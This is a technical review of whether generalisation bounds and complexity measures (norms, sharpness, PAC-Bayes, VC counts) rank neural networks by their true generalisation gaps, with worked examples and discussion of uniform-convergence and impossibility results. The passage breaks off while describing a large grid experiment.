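# Do generalisation bounds rank pretrained neural networks by their real generalisation gaps?

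## What is being compared, and what agreement means

Generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on data outside its training set. Researchers usually check it in a neural network by setting some labelled examples aside, training on the rest, and counting the mistakes on the examples set aside. Learning theory, the mathematics of how far results on a sample carry over to new data, provides formulas that take in the trained network, and often its training data, and return a number that should be higher for networks that generalise worse. Some of these formulas come with a proof that the error on new data will very probably stay below a stated value. Even a correct proof does not establish that a formula puts real networks in the right order, so researchers have to test that on networks they have trained or downloaded.

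Such a number would be useful when labelled data is scarce. Examples held out for testing can't be used for training, and Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, points out that some applications have too few to spare. With a guarantee computed from the training data alone, engineers could certify a network without a test set. They could also use the number to choose between candidate networks, or add it to the training objective to steer training towards networks that generalise.

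The scientific reason for studying generalisation bounds is to explain why networks generalise. A large network can fit a training set with random labels, essentially by memorising it, yet the same network trained on real labels does well on new data. Measuring error on a test set confirms this but doesn't explain it. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that test error is a sharp estimate but is useless as a theory, because it depends on every detail of the particular weights and data.

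### Errors, gaps and bounds

The training error of a network that sorts photographs into classes is the share of training photographs it labels wrongly. Its expected error is the probability that it mislabels a new photograph from the same source. Researchers can't compute that probability exactly because they don't have every photograph from the source, so they estimate it with the test error, which is the share of mistakes on photographs not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. For example, a network that mislabels 1% of its training photographs and 9% of its test photographs has a gap of 8 percentage points.

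Some studies replace error with loss, a graded penalty that also depends on the network's confidence. The term "generalization error" is also ambiguous. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), in *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, use it for the gap, whereas Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, use it for the error on new data.

A complexity measure is a number, computed from a trained network and possibly its training data, that is meant to rise with the gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, also allow it to depend on the optimiser, but not on held-out data. Norm-based measures are computed from the size of the weights. Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights are perturbed. A complexity measure does not have to be derived from a theorem, and the case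 for sharpness rested at first on experiments.

A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on the expected error, or on the gap, that holds with a stated probability, say 95%, over the random draw of the training set. Most bounds add the training error to a complexity term that shrinks as the training set grows. Adding the known training error to a bound on the gap gives a bound on the error, but Valle-Pérez and Louis note that a bound on the error does not always give a bound on the gap. Besides norm-based bounds, the most important family for deep networks is PAC-Bayes. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of networks whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution, and it grows with the distance between that distribution and one that the theorist fixed before seeing the data.

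A bound is called vacuous if it is true but useless because the limit it sets is no lower than the maximum possible error. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis, gives the example of a guarantee that a classifier's error will be less than 500%. A nonvacuous bound rules out at least some possible error values.

Vacuous bounds are common. The VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity, is the largest number of examples that a family of networks can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is typically at least the number of weights, so a bound built on it needs about as many training examples as weights before it drops below 100%. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) calculate that for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 72 units in a fully connected first layer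 are enough to make the bound vacuous.

### Closeness, order and trend

When people say that a bound "agrees" with practice, they may mean that its value is close to the true error (usually called "tight"), that it ranks networks in the right order, or that it follows the right trend as the training set or the network grows.

A bound can easily be close to the real gaps and still order networks wrongly, or be far from them and order networks correctly. Suppose network P has a gap of 3 points and network Q a gap of 5. A bound that allows 8 points for P and 7 for Q is close in both cases but orders them wrongly. A product of weight norms that comes to 4,000 for P and 9,000 for Q is far too large to be a useful guarantee, but it orders them correctly. Order depends on whether the slack in the bound stays about the same from one network to the next.

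A tighter bound therefore does not automatically rank networks better. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound within 8.0 points of the test error of a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. That is very good for an ordinary network trained from scratch. But competing networks can differ by less than 8 points on the same benchmark, so a bound this loose could still rank them in the wrong order.

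A bound can rise while the test error falls, even when the only change is more training data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, updating the weights after every example. They stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell in proportion to the training-set size raised to the power −0.43, while two well-known norm-based bounds rose at least as fast as the size to the power 0.68. With ten times the data, the error drops to a little over a third of its value and the bounds grow nearly fivefold or more. A bound that gets worse with more data is hard to accept as an explanation of generalisation. The failure does depend on the training set-up, since the bounds behaved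 better when the networks trained on larger batches of examples.

A bound may also get one trend right and another wrong. Classical bounds based on the number of weights correctly shrink with more data, but they grow as the network gets wider, even though wider networks often have smaller gaps in practice.

Valle-Pérez and Louis list closeness and the various trends as separate requirements, and argue that how much each matters depends on the use. Searching for a better architecture requires a bound that reflects differences between architectures, while deciding whether to pay for more data requires one that scales correctly with training set size.

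Ranking is the main question below. It is the fairest test of most existing measures, because Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, are probably right that bounds for modern networks are better read as diagnostics than as certificates. Many published measures are also bounds with constants or minor terms missing, and Dziugaite and colleagues point out that applying an increasing function to a measure does not change its ranking. However, a ranking ignores rates, so a measure that falls ten times too fast as the data grows still gets a perfect score for direction.

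### Counting reversed pairs

The standard score for comparing two orders is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Take every possible pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and it is reversed if that network has the smaller gap. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − reversed pairs) / all pairs.

The score is 1 when the two orders are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

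Suppose a measure orders four networks A, B, C and D from lowest complexity to highest, and their generalisation gaps are 2, 5, 4 and 9 points. Four networks make six pairs. The measure puts B below C, but B has the larger gap, so that pair is reversed. The other five pairs (A–B, A–C, A–D, B–D and C–D) agree. That gives τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The disagreement rate is the share of reversed pairs, here one in six, or 17%. With no ties it equals (1 − τ)/2, and it is often easier to interpret than τ. For example, a τ of 0.4 means that the measure orders three pairs in ten the wrong way round, compared with an average of five in ten for a coin flip. Dziugaite and colleagues call this quantity "sign-error".

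Kendall's τ ignores how much two networks' gaps differ, so reversing B and C, whose gaps differ by one point, lowers it as much as reversing A and D, whose gaps differ by seven. The score also depends on which networks are in the pool. Mouton describes a measure that correctly orders networks trained with different learning rates but does no better than chance on networks trained with different batch sizes. This measure can still get a good τ in a mixed pool, and the score alone would not show that the measure fails on batch size.

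### Test error and gap can give opposite orders

A network can have a lower test error than another but a larger generalisation gap. Suppose one network has a training error of 2% and a test error of 16%, and another has 12% and 18%. The first is the better one to use because it makes fewer mistakes on new data, but its gap is 14 points, while the second's is 6. A complexity measure that ranked networks perfectly by gap would therefore give the first network the worse score.

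This happens with real networks all the time. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report training and test errors for 30 image classifiers that come with the software library PyTorch. All of them label photographs from ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Four of the 30 show how far the two orders can diverge:

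| Network | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT L 16 V1 | 3.5% | 20.3% | 16.9 |
| VGG13 | 18.5% | 30.1% | 11.6 |
| RegNet Y 32GF V2 | 3.8% | 18.0% | 14.3 |
| ViT B 16 linear | 15.0% | 18.1% | 3.1 |

ViT L 16 V1 has a test error almost ten points lower than VGG13's, but a larger generalisation gap. The two networks at the bottom of the table have nearly the same test error, but one has a gap more than four times the other's.

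The 30 networks form 435 pairs, one of them tied on test error. In 158 of the other 434 (36%), counted from Than and Phan's figures, the network with the lower test error has the larger gap. So a measure that ordered these networks perfectly by test error would still disagree with the order of their gaps in 36% of pairs, not far from the 50% expected from a coin flip. A claim that a measure "predicts generalisation" in a pool like this is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies test error or the gap. Bounds on test error also include the training error, so they may order networks fairly well through that term alone, whatever the complexity term contributes.

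Ranking networks by gap and by test error gives the same order if every network has zero training error, because the gap then equals the test error. Dziugaite and colleagues trained their networks to that point and note this consequence. Their experiments therefore cannot show which of the two orders a measure would follow when training errors differ.

### Released networks and networks trained for a study

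Researchers who train networks for a study can control what varies between them. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss. If two of these networks differ only in depth, any difference in their generalisation gaps comes from depth or chance.

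A released pretrained network is one that somebody else trained and published with its weights, so whoever studies it has no control over how it was trained. In Than and Phan's pool, the training error alone ranges from 3.5% to 19.2%. Even networks with the same architecture can differ. PyTorch distributes two sets of weights for ResNet-50, one with 76.130% accuracy on ImageNet and one with 80.858%. According to its documentation, the older weights come from "a simple training recipe". The newer ones come from a later effort to update the library's weights with improved recipes, described in PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021).

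The deeper ResNet-152 also has an old and a new release, and here the release with the lower test error has the larger gap. By Than and Phan's figures, the new training recipe cut the test error from 21.7% to 17.7% and the training error from 10.1% to 5.2%, so the gap grew by about one percentage point. A measure that ranked the new release as more complex would order the gaps correctly, but it would look wrong to anyone who had only the test accuracies.

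The training data can differ too. The "linear" in ViT B 16 linear means that only a final linear classifier was fitted to ImageNet. The internal layers were trained on a separate collection of images and then frozen. Most of the network's weights were therefore never fitted to the ImageNet labels, which is probably a large part of why its gap is small.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately excluded data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images. They had found that networks trained with it often cannot fit their training data completely and also tend to generalise better. Any measure that reflects the training loss can then rank the networks correctly just because it separates those trained with augmentation from those trained without it. Altered copies of the same image also violate the standard proofs' assumption that training examples are independent.

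Released networks differ in many ways at once, so how well a measure ranks them does not show why it succeeds or fails. Controlled experiments make the reason easier to isolate, but their results may not apply to the networks people actually download. Jiang and colleagues tested 2,187 variants of one small design, and they concede that these networks are relatively small and unlike those in production.

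### Noise in the gap

The training error is an exact count over a fixed set of examples, but the test error is an estimate from a finite sample, so the gap is uncertain too. For a network with a true error of 10%, a test set of 10,000 images gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.3 points. An error of that size is negligible when two gaps differ by ten points, but it can determine which gap appears larger when they differ by a fifth of a point. The old and new releases of ResNet-101 in Than and Phan's pool have gaps of 12.12 and 12.11 points, so the order in which a measure ranks them should not count for or against it.

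Dziugaite and colleagues deal with this by discarding pairs that are too close to rank reliably. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent outcomes is likely to stray from its true value, and keep a pair only if the inequality guarantees a better than even chance that the measured order is the true one. With their 10,000 test images, this requires a difference of about 2 points. The rule is cautious because the inequality assumes the worst case. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks that differed only in width, it kept 328. Widening those networks barely changed their gaps, so most pairs had no order to predict.

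Jiang and colleagues show how much noise can lower the τ of an otherwise perfect measure. They took the measured gaps themselves, added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, and compared the resulting order with the original. The τ was 0.714, a disagreement rate of 14%. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it fell to 0.438, or 28%. Among networks that differed only in width, the 2-point noise lowered the average τ to 0.36. A low τ can therefore mean that the measure is bad, or that the gaps in the pool are too close together for any measure to rank them well.

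## What the bounds measure, and what their proofs imply about ranking

Most complexity measures depend on the number of weights in a network, the size of those weights, or the amount of noise the network tolerates in them. PAC-Bayes bounds combine weight size and noise tolerance. In the formulas below, a network has d layers, and layer k multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wₖ. Between layers, a ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero. The training set has m examples, and w is the list of all the weights.

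### Counting the weights

The crudest measure is the number of weights. The VC dimension is closely related to it. For ReLU networks, according to Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, it is at most about

d × (number of weights),

up to logarithmic factors. The bound that Jiang and colleagues derive from it for convolutional networks has a leading constant of 4,000, which makes it hopeless as a guarantee. They test it anyway, and also test the plain count, since they suspect that parts of the bound are artefacts of the proof.

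A count of a network's weights depends only on its architecture. The old and new releases of ResNet-50 have the same number of weights, so a count gives them the same value even if their generalisation gaps differ. The same is true of a network trained on real labels and one of the same architecture that has memorised random labels. A count can only rank architectures by size, with larger ones ranked as worse, although larger networks often have smaller gaps.

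### Norms and margins

Norms depend on the trained weights, so they can differ between networks with the same architecture. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 1 has a spectral norm of 3 and a Frobenius norm of √10, or about 3.2.

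A norm means little unless it is compared with the scale of the network's output. Multiplying the last layer by ten makes every class score ten times larger but doesn't change which class the network picks. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can keep falling after the training error reaches zero, because larger scores make the predictions more confident. The weights therefore keep growing, and their norm mostly reflects when training stopped. Neyshabur and colleagues call it "meaningless" to compare the raw norms of networks found by different optimisers.

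The usual remedy is to divide by the margin, which for each example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin grows with the output scale just as the norms do. One odd training image could determine the smallest margin, so Neyshabur and colleagues use the 5th percentile of the margins instead, and Jiang and colleagues use the 10th.

The best-known bound of this kind is the spectrally normalised margin bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in 2017. Without logarithmic factors, and in the notation of Nagarajan and Kolter, it is

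expected error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + C · B/(γ√m) · ∏ₖ ‖Wₖ‖₂ · [ Σₖ ( ‖Wₖ − Zₖ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wₖ‖₂ )^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

Here C is a constant, B is the length of the longest possible input, γ is a margin, and Zₖ is the matrix of layer k's weights before training. ∏ₖ and Σₖ are the product and sum over the layers. The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's columns.

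The product of spectral norms is an upper limit on how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input. Dividing this product by γ indicates how easily a small input change could flip a label. The last factor measures how far training has moved each layer, relative to that layer's spectral norm.

A product over layers grows exponentially with depth unless the spectral norms are near or below 1. Jiang and colleagues therefore also try taking the d-th root of the product of squared spectral norms and multiplying it by the depth, d. This doesn't change the ranking of networks of equal depth, but it can reverse the ranking of networks of different depths. Suppose one network has four layers with spectral norm 3 and another has eight layers with spectral norm 2. The products of squared norms are 6,561 and 65,536, so the deeper network looks about ten times as complex. The rooted versions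 are 36 and 32, so the deeper network looks slightly simpler. We can't tell from the theory which version should follow the gaps.

Two other norm-based measures come up repeatedly in the experiments. The path norm follows every route from an input unit to an output unit, multiplies the squared weights along the route, and adds up the results:

path norm = Σ over paths of ∏ (weight on the path)².

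There are far too many paths to list, but there is a shortcut. Square every weight, feed the network an input made entirely of ones, and add up the outputs. (Some versions then take a square root, which doesn't affect the order.)

The Frobenius distance from initialisation is

Σₖ ‖Wₖ − Zₖ‖_F²,

the squared distance the weights have travelled during training. The case for measuring from the starting point is that random initial weights already have a large norm. In earlier work, Nagarajan and Kolter had argued that distance from zero grows with the square root of a network's width, while distance from initialisation does not grow with width at all.

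### Joining distance to sharpness

McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound compares a prior P, the distribution over weights fixed in advance, with a posterior Q, which can depend on the data in any way. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every Q satisfies

average expected error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ].

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(v)/P(v)) when the weights v are drawn from Q. It is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as Q moves away from P.

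The simplest choice for a neural network is two Gaussian clouds of the same width σ, with P centred on the initial weights w⁰ and Q on the trained weights w. A draw from Q is then v = w + u, where u is random noise with standard deviation σ in every weight. The logarithm of the density ratio is

(‖w − w⁰ + u‖² − ‖u‖²) / (2σ²) = (‖w − w⁰‖² + 2u·(w − w⁰)) / (2σ²).

The noise is symmetric around zero, so the term with u averages out, which leaves

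KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w⁰‖² / (2σ²).

The divergence is the squared distance from initialisation over twice the noise variance. Sharpness comes in through the training error. The average training error under Q is the training error of w itself plus the rise that the noise causes, which Neyshabur and colleagues call expected sharpness. The bound becomes

average expected error ≤ training error + expected sharpness + √[ (‖w − w⁰‖²/(2σ²) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ].

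More noise makes the last term smaller but raises the expected sharpness. A network in a flat region of the loss can tolerate a lot of noise before its training error rises, so it can have a small divergence even if training has moved its weights a long way.

The noise level belongs to the prior, so one can't tune it freely after seeing the network. Jiang and colleagues instead search a predefined list of fewer than 20,000 values, which adds ln 20,000, or about 10, to the numerator. For each network they take the largest σ that keeps the average training error at or below 10%. The logarithmic terms are the same for all networks trained on the same data, so the bound's ranking of them depends only on the ratio ‖w − w⁰‖/σ.

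Take two invented networks trained on 50,000 images, with δ = 0.01:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | 20 | 15 |
| Largest tolerable noise σ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| Square-root term of the bound | 0.45 | 0.67 |

B's weights moved less during training, so a bound based on distance alone ranks B as the simpler network. The PAC-Bayes bound ranks B as the more complex one because B tolerates only half as much noise. Both bounds are valid, and the theory doesn't determine which network has the larger generalisation gap.

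Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether combining sharpness with norms helps. They trained VGG networks, an older convolutional design, on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the 10,000 correct labels perfectly, but those that had also memorised more random labels did worse on test images. Norms divided by the margin rose with test error, while sharpness alone tracked it poorly. Among networks with the same expected sharpness, those with higher test error had larger norms, as the PAC-Bayes bound would suggest. This evidence is encouraging but rather weak, because memorising random labels is an artificial way to produce bad networks. Jiang and colleagues warn that conclusions from such networks may not carry over to ordinary ones.

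The measures did worse in a second, less artificial experiment. Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer networks of increasing width on MNIST, and the wider ones generalised better. The joint PAC-Bayes measure correctly fell with width up to 128 hidden units but did not track the improvement beyond that. The squared-weight path norm seemed to do better, but only without the width factor that its proof requires.

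### Noise that differs between weights

The PAC-Bayes bound above concerns noisy copies of the network, whereas people use the network without noise. A margin argument closes the distance between the two. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no class score by γ/4 or more on any input. Then

expected error of w ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4√[ (KL + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ].

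Many norm-based bounds are derived this way. The product of the spectral norms limits how far noise in the weights can shift the output, so it determines how large the noise scale σ can be. Substituting that σ into the divergence gives a bound in terms of weight norms.

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, generalise this route. Earlier proofs mostly used noise of equal size in every weight, although a trained network is far more sensitive to some changes than to others. Yi and colleagues give the noise a covariance matrix σ²R, so that it can be large in harmless directions and small in harmful ones. They describe the network's sensitivity with a matrix A, chosen so that noise u changes no class score by more than ‖Au‖₂. With a prior centred on zero, the divergence for N weights is

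KL = ½ [ ‖w‖²/σ² + Tr(R) − ln det(R) − N ],

where Tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries of R and det(R) its determinant. Minimising an upper bound on this expression gives

R* = ( I + (16κ‖w‖²/γ²) AᵀA )⁻¹, with κ ≈ 4.05.

The more a direction affects the output, the larger AᵀA is along it and the less noise R* assigns to it.

Different assumptions about A produce different norm-based bounds. For ordinary layers, most of them contain the spectral complexity

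Φ(w) = ∏ₖ ‖Wₖ‖₂² · Σₖ ‖Wₖ‖_F² / ‖Wₖ‖₂²,

and they differ in what multiplies it. In the older bound with equal noise, the multiplier is d²h ln(dh) for a network of width h. Yi and colleagues get d²h² if A treats all directions within a layer alike, which is better for very deep networks and worse for wide ones. If only as many directions matter as there are classes, K, the multiplier drops to d²K. With ten layers of width 1,000 and ten classes, the factors after d² are about 9,200, 1,000,000 and 10. After the square root, the low-rank bound is some 30 times smaller than the older one, if the hidden constants are similar.

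That gain barely affects ranking. Among networks with the same architecture, d, h and K are constants, so all three versions rank by Φ(w)/γ², apart from a small logarithmic term and the share of low-margin examples. The versions can rank networks of different widths differently, since doubling the width quadruples h² but leaves K unchanged. They can also differ on convolutional networks, where Yi and colleagues replace the norms of the full weight matrices with norms of the filters.

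The smaller bounds also need stronger assumptions. The low-rank version holds when only K directions per layer influence the output; otherwise, the matrix A returns to its worst-case form. This condition seems demanding, because the sensitive directions can differ between inputs. Yi and colleagues compare their bounds with earlier ones by formula and include no experiment on trained networks in the main text, so it is unknown whether the new measures rank networks by their real gaps any better.

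### Why a true bound can rank wrongly

If two networks have generalisation gaps of 3 and 6 points, bounds of 60 and 40 points are both valid but rank the networks in the wrong order. This happens because the slack, the difference between the bound and the gap, differs by 23 points between the networks, while the gaps differ by only 3.

Such differences in slack come from how the proofs work. A typical proof bounds the largest gap among all networks whose complexity is at most some value. When the complexity measure is a norm, a larger norm admits more networks, so the largest gap grows and the bound rises. The proof therefore establishes a relation between the norm and the bound. How far a particular trained network's gap falls below the bound depends on the data and the optimiser, which usually don't appear in the formula.

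A tight enough bound would rank networks correctly. If a bound never exceeds the true gap by more than ε points, it correctly orders any two networks whose gaps differ by more than ε. It would order the two networks above correctly if it exceeded each gap by less than 3 points.

### Rescaling the layers

A more basic problem is that some measures can change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. So if one layer's weights and biases (the constants it adds) are multiplied by ten, and the next layer's weights are divided by ten, the network still computes exactly the same function. Jiang and colleagues credit Dinh and colleagues (2017) with showing how easily this kind of rescaling can manipulate sharpness.

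The smallest example has one hidden unit and two weights, a and b, and computes b · max(0, ax). Let both weights start training at 0.5 and end at 1, then multiply a by ten and divide b by ten:

| Quantity | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared weight norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Squared distance from initialisation | 0.5 | 90.41 |
| Rise in output when b grows by 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
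| Product of spectral norms | 1 | 1 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 |

The two networks make the same prediction for every input, so they have the same gap. But one has fifty times the squared norm of the other, and the same small change to b has ten times the effect on its output. A large enough factor could move a network to the bottom of any ranking by weight norm or raw sharpness without changing its predictions.

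Combining norm and sharpness in a PAC-Bayes bound with equal noise doesn't solve this. In the example, the norm goes up and the tolerable noise goes down. Both changes raise the bound, so it remains valid but becomes looser.

Rescaling does not change the product of spectral norms, because the factors of ten cancel, and it does not change Φ(w) either. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky stays the same only when it measures distance from zero. If it measures distance from the initial weights, its value changes, because rescaling moves the trained weights but not the initial ones. The path norm stays the same even if each hidden unit has its own factor, since every path into a unit also leaves it. For sharpness, researchers can make the noise proportional to the size of each weight, so that adding 10% to b raises the output by 10% in both columns of the table.

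The example proves that raw norms and raw sharpness don't depend only on the function a network computes. They could still rank networks well in practice, because ordinary training doesn't multiply layers by arbitrary constants. But the scale of the weights can still be misleading in networks with batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's outputs and so cancels the scale of the weights before it. Jiang and colleagues merge this step into the neighbouring weights before they compute any measure. Two studies that handled it differently could get different rankings from the same networks.

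### Uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter found that their norm-based bounds on MNIST grew with the training set while the test error fell, and they traced the growth to the norms. The distance from initialisation increased at least as fast as m to the power 0.4, where m is the number of training examples, and the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to m. Ten times the data multiplied the product by ten, while the √m in the denominator divided the bound by only about three. When theorists replaced the number of weights, which doesn't depend on the amount of data, with norms, they made the bounds sensitive to training but also introduced a dependence on m that they hadn't noticed.

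*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's later, longer treatment, also considers the milder explanation that the network's margins are unusual only around the training examples. It reports no strong evidence for this and attributes the problem to the proof technique.

That technique, uniform convergence, bounds the difference between sample error and expected error for every network in a class at once. One way to tighten the bound is to shrink the class by leaving out networks that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as possible, keeping only the networks that gradient descent outputs for a given data source. They construct cases in which all of these networks have expected error below some small ε, yet the best possible bound of this type is still at least 1 − ε. If the networks are wrong on fewer than 1% of new examples, the bound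 allows a gap of 99 percentage points or more.

A simplified version of their linear case shows how that can happen. Each input has one coordinate that carries the label and thousands that contain random noise. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and adds to them the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. On a new input, the noise nearly cancels, so the coordinate that carries the label determines the prediction, which is correct. On a training input, the noise matches noise already added to the weights, which moves the score further towards the correct label.

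Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a new sample that is exactly as likely as the original. The noise that the classifier absorbed in training now pushes its outputs towards the wrong labels. If this effect is strong enough, the classifier's error on the new sample is close to 100%, even though its expected error is close to zero. A uniform convergence bound has to be at least as large as that difference, because gradient descent could have produced this classifier.

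The classifier does worse on the sample than on new data, so the difference is harmless. A bound that only limited how much worse a classifier does on new data than on the sample might not be affected. Nagarajan and Kolter answer that nearly all existing techniques limit the difference in both directions, and that in their examples even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous.

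The theorem covers a linear classifier, a sufficiently wide ReLU network and an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, each on a data source designed for the purpose. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. This is a large exception because weight decay is routine in practice. Their conclusion was also contentious from the start. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer called the results important, and another found the title's claim original but did not think it was correct.

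The most direct reply came from Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They accept that the trained classifier may not belong to any fixed class with a tight two-sided bound. They then bound its error indirectly, through a surrogate that is related to it and easier to control:

expected error of network = (expected error of network − expected error of surrogate) + gap of surrogate + training error of surrogate.

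The surrogate may fit the training data less well, provided its own gap is easy to bound. In the linear case above, one could set all the noise weights to zero. The resulting classifier uses only the informative coordinate, predicts almost the same labels on new inputs, and retains no memorised noise that would make it misclassify a reversed sample. Negrea and colleagues prove that surrogates of this general kind work in two examples, one inspired by Nagarajan and Kolter's and one in which removing noise produces the surrogate.

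So uniform convergence can contribute to an explanation even where it fails when applied directly. This requires finding a suitable surrogate and controlling the first bracket, which is easy in a constructed example where the noise coordinates are known, but much harder for an image network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* similarly notes that this reply and a related one by Bartlett and colleagues need either a surrogate or a restricted setting. Ranking is further complicated because the complexity term now describes the surrogates, and two networks' surrogates could have gaps in the opposite order to those of the networks themselves. The same applies to compression bounds, which hold for a compressed copy of the network.

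### No bound can be tight everywhere

Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns one proof technique, whereas *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) covers any formula that could serve as a bound. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data source, and they prove that no such bound exists when the network is overparameterised. A network is overparameterised, roughly, if it could fit far more labellings than the training data can rule out.

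In a hypothetical world of 1,000 images, each image is either a cat or a dog, and a network can produce any labelling of them. Someone picks the true labels at random and trains the network on 500 of the images. In one scenario, the training procedure happens to output the true labelling, so the expected error is zero. In another, it outputs a random labelling that fits the 500 training images and gets about half of the other 500 wrong, so the expected error is about 25% over all 1,000 images.

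A formula that uses only the training set and the finished network must return the same number in both scenarios, because each combination of training set and network is as likely in one as in the other. That number is off by at least 12.5 points in one of them.

The general theorem replaces the 1,000 images with the VC dimension D. When the number of training examples n is at most D/2, any such formula is off by at least about (D − n)/(4D) for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and data source in at least one of the two scenarios. This minimum error is about 12.5 percentage points when n is half of D and approaches 25 when n is much smaller.

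Real labels are not random, and no real training procedure is given the truth in advance. Gastpar and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for formulas that also receive a full description of the training algorithm. It shows that if the algorithm does well on some suitable family of problems, no such formula can accurately estimate its error across all problems. An algorithm with a helpful bias succeeds when the truth matches that bias and fails when it doesn't, and a small training set may be consistent with either case.

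They work this out for parity functions, which report whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of input bits is odd, and for an extension to more labels. With 11 labels, about as many as in MNIST or CIFAR-10, a learner in their setting either makes no errors or is wrong about 91% of the time. No formula can estimate its true error to within 45 percentage points more than about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Some neural networks can learn parities, but this is an unusual problem and very different from classifying photographs.

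Gastpar and colleagues think the first theorem covers VC bounds, norm and margin bounds, sharpness measures and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. They acknowledge that others may disagree about which published bounds meet their definitions, or may think that uniform tightness isn't important. Someone who has computed a bound for one network can compare it with the test error.

The last objection seems right for most practical purposes. Dziugaite and Roy's nonvacuous PAC-Bayes bound for MNIST doesn't contradict the theorem, because it only needs to be good for that data and training method. Gastpar and colleagues say the bound relies on an unstated assumption, for example that training finds a flat minimum not too far from the initial weights. They would like theorists to state such assumptions so that others can check where they hold.

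### What this leaves open about order

The argument behind Gastpar and colleagues' first theorem extends quite easily to ranking, although neither impossibility result is itself about ranking. Suppose two networks both fit the training set perfectly but disagree on some new images. Either network's labels could be the true ones, and the other network would then have the larger gap. A measure computed only from the networks and the training set gives the same order in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. No such measure can therefore rank every pair correctly for every possible labelling of the images.

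For image classifiers, though, the labelling is fixed, so a measure that tracks the gaps on CIFAR-10 isn't refuted by failing when the labels are random. Similarly, Gastpar and colleagues allow that sharpness might be a good estimator for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent from random initial weights, even though it can't be one for all training algorithms. Measurements are needed to show whether it is, or whether it at least ranks those networks correctly.

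In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment, the training errors were so low that the gaps fell along with the test error as the training set grew. If two such networks differ only in the amount of training data and follow that trend, the bounds put them in the wrong order. This alone could reverse many pairs in a pool that mixes training sets of very different sizes, but it has no effect when every network has trained on the same number of examples.

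## The experiment on ten thousand purpose-trained networks

Before 2019, researchers who proposed a complexity measure usually tested it on a few networks, or varied one thing at a time, such as the width or the share of random labels, as Neyshabur and colleagues did. Nobody could tell from such tests whether the measure would work on other networks. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran the same test of more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 networks. They also introduced a new score, which later studies have borrowed along with much of the rest of their method.

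### A grid of small networks

All the networks resemble Network-in-Network, an older design for classifying images. Each is a stack of identical blocks, and each block has one layer of 3 × 3 filters followed by two layers of 1 × 1 filters. Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks |
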